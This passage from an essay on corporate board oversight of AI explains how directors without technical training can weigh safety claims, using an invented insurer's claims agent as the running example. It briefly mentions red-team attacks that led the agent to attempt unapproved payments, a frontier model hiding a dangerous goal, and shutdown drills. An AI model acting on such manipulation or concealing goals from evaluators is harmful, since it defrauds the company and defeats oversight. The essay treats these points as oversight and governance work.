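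Certification has limits even in accounting, where the standards are detailed. Richard Scrushy, the founder of the healthcare company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive whom prosecutors charged with signing false certificates under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Several of his finance chiefs pleaded guilty in a huge accounting fraud, but in 2005 a jury acquitted Scrushy, who said he had not known about it. AI safety would be harder to certify. An executive could sign "our model is safe" in good faith and nobody could prove it wrong, whereas someone can check a claim such as "every large payment had an approval". A certificate is therefore most useful when it covers a rule that someone can check, and the signer should have to name the checks that support it.

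## What directors without technical training can ask for and judge

An executive may certify that every large payment was approved and name the checks behind that statement, but a director still has to decide whether to believe it. A sceptic would say that most directors lack the expertise to judge a safety claim about AI, so they can only trust whoever presents it, and their approval adds nothing to management's word.

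Philosophers have long discussed a general version of this argument. John Hardwig held that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, replied that a novice who lacks an expert's reasons for a conclusion can still have good reasons to think the expert has them. For example, a juror who did not see a crime can find out whether a witness was at the scene and has good eyesight.

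### Five kinds of evidence open to a novice

Goldman lists five things a novice can consider: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their expertise, their interests and their track records.

Many statements in an expert's argument are "esoteric", meaning an outsider cannot check them, but some are "exoteric", meaning an outsider can. A director cannot check the esoteric claim "The model has no hidden tendency to overpay", but can check the exoteric claim "We ran these tests before the supplier changed the model" by comparing two dates. Even a debate over esoteric claims offers some evidence, because an expert who answers every objection probably knows more than one who leaves several unanswered. Boards seldom get this evidence because they usually hear only from management. The insurer's chair could change that by inviting the head of claims and the leader of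 the red team to the same meeting.

Goldman warns that quick, polished answers are a poor sign of expertise. Levy (2024) goes further in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, expecting a well-prepared debater to outshine any genuine expert who is not also a skilled debater. A board can reduce the debater's advantage by asking for objections and replies in writing.

Agreement between experts is weaker evidence than it seems if one of them copied the other. Suppose an auditor passes 90% of sound systems and 30% of unsound ones. A director who starts out thinking a system is equally likely to be sound or unsound should be 75% confident in it if it passes (0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.3)). If a second auditor with the same record examines the system independently and also passes it, the director's confidence should rise to 90% (0.81 ÷ (0.81 + 0.09)). If the second auditor would have agreed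 with the first regardless, confidence should stay at 75%. In Goldman's analysis, a second opinion adds evidence only if the second expert is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. A director can ask the second auditor what he or she examined that the first did not.

Credentials are a form of agreement too, since the people who award them vouch for someone's knowledge. They help less with AI auditors than with accountants because AI auditing is a young field. A board could instead ask an auditor's earlier clients what the auditor found that they didn't already know.

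It is much easier for an outsider to discover an expert's interests than to detect a bias that a whole field shares. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. The gap is a good reason to find out who gains from a favourable safety report, though it does not prove that money distorted the results. Companies may have funded studies only of their more promising drugs.

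Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. Few people can predict whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether there is one. An astronomer who is repeatedly right about eclipses must know something other people do not.

A board can build such a record for its managers. Each quarter, the insurer's head of claims could write down 20 predictions, each made with 90% confidence. One might be that staff will find a planted breach by the next morning. About 18 should come true. If only 12 do, the head of claims is almost certainly overconfident. If the predictions were independent and each had a 90% chance of coming true, 12 or fewer would do so less than once in 2,000 quarters. This method fails for rare disasters, because a manager who predicts no catastrophe next quarter will nearly always be right,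 however bad the controls are.

Levy accepts that people use Goldman's criteria, but argues that the criteria only extend trust from sources people already believe to new ones. To correct misplaced trust, a novice would need the expertise that the criteria are supposed to replace. For example, scientists routinely and properly rely on each other's work, so it takes knowledge of a field to tell healthy reliance from groupthink. A director trying to judge whether two AI evaluators are independent enough has the same difficulty.

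This objection is strong for a member of the public reading about climate science, but a board has more power. Goldman, who calls his own conclusion "decidedly mixed", notes that a juror cannot collect a witness's track record. Directors can order one, choose who does the checking, demand predictions before the results are in, and plant a test whose answer they already know. These powers are enough to answer the sceptic about the insurer's payment rule, but not about whether a frontier model has learned to hide a dangerous goal. On that question, directors of a frontier developer should admit that their view depends largely on trust in the evaluators.

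### Checks that directors can make themselves

Directors can trace a single incident from the first alarm to the fix, using the original messages and logs instead of a summary. Suppose a director picks the insurer's 40 unapproved payments to repair firms. The messages show that an adjuster asked about a missing approval on 4 April and that a supervisor closed the query the same day. Nobody looked again until an outside reviewer compared the payment log with the bank's list in January. A director who can't read code can still see that nobody acted on the warning for nine months, and can ask whether anyone has tested the fix with new cases.

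Before a release, a director can ask what test result would stop it. If no result would, the tests have no part in the decision. Managers can easily invent a threshold after seeing the results, so the director should ask for the document that set the threshold and check that it is dated before the test.

Directors should also read some of the failures behind an error rate, since the rate doesn't show how serious each one is. The insurer's agent and adjusters disagree on 12,000 claims a year. A director could read the ten that involve the most money and ten chosen at random. Memorable cases can mislead people about how common a problem is, so the director still needs the rate.

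The audit committee can meet internal and external auditors without managers in the room. Two good questions are "What did you ask to see and not get?" and "What would you check if you had another month?" Setting aside 15 minutes for this at every meeting keeps a private conversation from looking like a sign of trouble.

A shutdown drill tests whether people can stop the system. Walker and Fallon Smith, writing in March 2026 for the magazine of the accountancy body ACCA, want a named senior person to have the authority to press the "kill-switch". A director who watches a drill can see whether that person answers the phone, how long the shutdown takes and whether payments already in the queue still go out. The insurer's agent handles about 1,100 claims a day, so if the shutdown takes 22 minutes, it will handle about 17 more. The drill should also show whether the adjusters can cope without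 the agent.

Finally, directors can read the bonus terms of everyone who can approve a release. If those terms reward only savings and launch dates, the people vouching for safety have a financial incentive to hurry. Popular advice can make this worse. *Implementing AI Governance* (Sandlin, Ludwig and van Giffen, 2025), a guide from the US National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD), lists it as a good sign when a company links career progression to employees' use of AI and their success with it. The guide adds that incentives should fit the company's values, but a board that follows this advice should make sure that delaying an unsafe launch also counts as success.

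### A one-page report to the board

The insurer could put its main safety claims on one page each quarter. In this invented example, a "stop" means the agent can no longer make payments but can still recommend them.

| Claim | Evidence | Who checked it | Date and version | What was not tested | What triggers a stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No payment above $5,000 goes out without earlier approval | All 8,100 large payments on the bank's list had approval | Internal audit | July to September, versions 13 and 14 | Whether approvers read the claims | One unapproved payment |
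| Approvers catch most bad claims | They stopped 24 of 30 planted claims | Internal audit | July to September, versions 13 and 14 | The busy weeks after a storm | Fewer than 20 of 30 stopped |
| Fraudsters cannot talk the agent into an unapproved payment | In 1,000 attacks the agent attempted 12, and the payment software blocked them all | An outside laboratory | 12 August, version 13 | Version 14, in use since 3 September | One attack that moves money |
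| Staff can shut the agent down within 15 minutes | The drill took 22 minutes | Two directors, who watched it | 18 September, version 14 | Nights and weekends | A second drill that takes over 15 minutes |

A director with no technical training can find two problems on this page. The shutdown was too slow, and the laboratory attacked a version that the insurer no longer uses. The payment block still works the same way, but the new version may find another way to pay, so the laboratory should repeat its attacks.

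The page's value depends on which claims it includes. Sandlin and colleagues warn of "circular governance", in which the people being overseen set the terms of that oversight. The board should therefore choose the claims and the stopping points itself, and have internal audit compile the page. If every claim passes every quarter, directors should ask whether the claims are too easy to pass.

A typical dashboard for the same quarter might show 100,000 claims handled, 97% agreement with adjusters, an average decision time of 40 seconds and $2 million saved. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Risk, Return High Among Corporate Board Priorities*, a Deloitte specialist suggests that companies waiting for a financial return should track adoption rates, productivity gains and risk mitigation. Corporate Board Member's *As Gen AI Enters The Boardroom, Five Director Must-Dos For 2026*, written by a firm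 that sells AI governance services, reports that directors want dashboards of accuracy and drift (a gradual change in a model's performance), escalation paths and a documented kill switch. These are closer to safety evidence, although a documented kill switch may never have been tested.

The dashboard and the one-page report support different parts of the same decisions:

| Decision | What the dashboard offers | What the one-page report offers |
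|---|---|---|
| Extend the agent to car insurance | What it saves on home claims | A list of the checks to repeat for car claims |
| Keep version 14 running | Whether accuracy has fallen | A warning that nobody has attacked this version |
| Raise the approval limit to $8,000 | How many claims the agent handles and how fast | How many bad claims approvers catch now |
| Renew the supplier's contract | Quality and savings | A sign that the model changed before the insurer could retest it |

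### What to demand from a supplier

If version 14 contains a new model that the supplier introduced at short notice, better testing at the insurer will not prevent the same gap next time. The contract might. AICD's *A Director’s Guide to AI Governance* (2026), which the Australian Institute of Company Directors wrote with the Human Technology Institute in Sydney, stresses that a company remains accountable for risks that start with its vendors. It advises boards to confirm that contracts cover reporting by the provider, notice of incidents and the right to run tests. The insurer could turn this into specific terms:

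| Term | What the insurer could ask for | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of changes | 30 days' notice of a new model, and the right to keep the old one until tests are complete | Urgent security repairs cannot wait, so notice may have to come afterwards |
| Logs | A record, kept for a year, of which model version handled each request | Long storage costs money and may intrude on customers' privacy |
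| Incident reports | A report within 72 hours of any fault that could affect the insurer, even if another customer found it | The two sides have to agree on what counts as a fault |
| Audit rights | The full text of independent audits, and written permission to attack the service in tests | A supplier with thousands of customers cannot let each one inspect its offices |

The contract should permit red-team attacks on the service, because a supplier's standard terms may forbid attempts to get round its safeguards. It should also cover the supplier's own suppliers. AICD points out that a model often runs on a cloud company's computers, so a fault there can affect a customer who has no contract with that company.

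A medium-sized insurer may be unable to change a large developer's standard contract, but it can compare suppliers' terms before it buys, or buy through a software firm that will accept better terms. Without the supplier's consent, it can also keep its own log of everything it sends and receives, and require approval for every payment after a change of model until it has finished testing the new model. Directors should also ask when the company last used each of its contractual rights, because an unused audit clause produces no evidence.

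### What published guidance asks for

Most guidance for directors addresses whether a company has policies and structures, and much less often whether they work. The NACD guide suggests four risk indicators: the number of outside AI tools in use, the number of unsanctioned tools found in audits, total spending on outside AI, and the share of spending that goes to the top three vendors. The count of unsanctioned tools measures whether staff follow a policy, but none of the four would show that an approved agent had broken a payment limit.

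The questions and warning signs in AICD's guide are similar, and mostly concern missing strategies, unclear responsibilities and policies not updated for AI. Its short passage on assurance is better, describing how outside auditors can verify that controls are effective. Bafus, Bell and Grasso (2026) also concentrate on a governance framework in *AI in the Boardroom*, a briefing from the law firm Fenwick, but they want boards to ensure that companies regularly test and audit their AI systems. The Governance Institute of Australia (2026) comes much closer to the subject of evidence by asking how a director can demonstrate that an AI agent's decisions and actions were reasonable and lawful.

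Walker and Fallon Smith want directors to ask management for its figures on a system's completeness, accuracy and timeliness, and to ask what triggers action when one of them fails. Directors should then ask when the figures last showed a problem and how the company found out. If management cannot produce the figures on request, Walker and Fallon Smith conclude that the controls are not yet in place. They also suggest asking how many decisions the AI makes each day, how many a person reviews, and what happens when there are too many to review.

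A director at a company that already uses AI agents could complete most of the checklists in the longer guides without seeing any test results. Policies are still necessary, since an auditor cannot look for breaches of a rule nobody has written, and these guides also have to serve charities and small firms that may have no AI policy at all.

### How prepared directors say they are

Surveys suggest that boards discuss AI more than they examine it. Of the 211 respondents to a 2025 NACD question about AI oversight, more than 62% said their board had set aside agenda time for AI. Just under 25% said it had written AI oversight into committee charters, and only 21% said it had carried out an audit to find out where the company was using AI. Without such an audit, a board may not know which AI systems the company has.

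In late 2025 the Human Technology Institute asked 419 Australian directors, executives and other decision-makers which roles were primarily responsible for ensuring that AI systems operate safely, lawfully and responsibly, and respondents could name more than one. AICD's guide reports that only 21.8% named the board, while 52.9% named the chief executive and 46.1% a technology or data chief.

Directors are also critical of their own boards. Walker and Fallon Smith cite a 2025 Gartner survey in which 80% of non-executive directors said their board's current practices were inadequate for overseeing AI. NACD's *2026 Public Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey* (2026), which surveyed 192 people who serve on or support public company boards, identifies a gap between how boards discuss risk and the information they need. Corporate Board Member's *What Directors Think 2026* (2026) reports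 that 53% of directors do not often receive real-time data between meetings. In PwC's *Board effectiveness* (2026), only 41% of 523 executives rated their board's overall effectiveness as excellent or good, although this was the highest share since at least 2021 and the question was not specifically about AI.

Some of the figures appear to conflict. In OnBoard's *2026 Board Effectiveness Survey* (2026), 92% of directors said they used AI for board work. *How boards are using AI today* (Cooper and Morrison, 2026) reports that most respondents to a Deloitte survey did not know whether their directors used it. OnBoard sells software to boards, so its sample may over-represent directors who like technology. Deloitte surveyed members of the Society for Corporate Governance, a professional body, who answered for their companies. Both results could be accurate if many directors use AI without telling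 their companies.

### Whether to add a technical director

Boards that lack AI expertise can recruit a director who has built AI systems. Such a director can tell when an answer avoids the question and can ask follow-ups that colleagues would not think of, but directors with this background are rare. PR Newswire's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026) reports that the share of large US companies' directors with disclosed AI expertise rose only from 1.5% in 2021 to 2.7% in 2025. The share of those companies that disclosed AI as a risk rose from 12% to 83% between 2023 and 2025.

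Boards do not seem to treat their lack of technical expertise as urgent. When PwC asked US directors about choosing their next colleague, 81% rated a fit with the board's culture "very important" and 27% said the same of specialised expertise. But among directors who wanted to replace a colleague, the share who cited insufficient expertise rose from 21% in 2025 to 39% in 2026.

The main argument against relying on one technical director is that everyone else may defer to that person. Sandlin and colleagues warn that boards cannot simply rely on the expertise of a single director or committee. On Goldman's analysis, if eleven directors always vote with the twelfth, their votes add no evidence. AI expertise is also narrow, so someone who built a shopping recommendation system may know little about how fraudsters attack an AI agent. EY's *Five ways boards can respond to investor expectations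 on AI* reports that some investors no longer find "technology" a specific enough description of a director's skills.

As alternatives, AICD suggests training the existing directors or setting up an advisory committee of experts. The insurer would probably get more from an adviser who reports to the board and an internal auditor who understands AI than from a new director, because they can spend weeks on the evidence, while a director has only a few hours before each meeting. A frontier developer's board constantly decides on technical risks, so it needs several technical directors who can disagree with each other. Either kind of board could test candidates by giving them a page like the insurer's and seeing whether they notice that the attack test covered the wrong version.

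### Using AI to question management's papers

Directors can also use AI to help them. Birchall (2026), in *Bots in the boardroom*, reports that boards use it to summarise papers, rehearse meetings and challenge management. Telstra, Australia's largest telecommunications company, has built an AI agent to help directors analyse their board papers. Jørgensen, who works for a company that sells board software, argues that AI narrows the gap between what directors and executives know, and that courts and investors may come to expect more of directors as a result. Bafus and colleagues also think AI could help boards rely less on management's account.

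An AI tool is well suited to comparing this quarter's board papers with the last ten. It could flag a risk that has disappeared from the list without explanation, or a change in how management counts incidents. But it can only analyze what it receives, so it could not have found the 400 payments in the purchasing system if the insurer's managers did not know about them. The tool is also a poor second opinion on the claims agent if both run on the same model.

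Bafus and colleagues add that a director who uploads confidential papers to an outside service may lose control of them, weaken the company's right to keep its lawyers' advice private, and create records that an opponent could obtain in a lawsuit. They also worry that well-informed directors will start second-guessing decisions that belong to management. Despite these risks, 63% of boards in the OnBoard survey had no formal policy on using AI, and only 6% enforced one with signatures and reviews.

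In *ASIC v Bekier*, a 2026 Federal Court of Australia judgment quoted by AICD, Justice Michael Lee saw nothing inherently objectionable in directors getting help from AI. But he warned against a "quiet normalisation of private reliance" on computer-made summaries without an agreed policy, and against using AI as an excuse for sending directors undisciplined papers.

Directors take less risk when they use AI to suggest questions than when they use it to replace reading, because a pointless question wastes a minute of a meeting, while a summary that omits one line could hide a breach. The insurer's board could test this on old papers by giving an approved tool the one-page report above and checking whether its output flags that the laboratory tested version 13.
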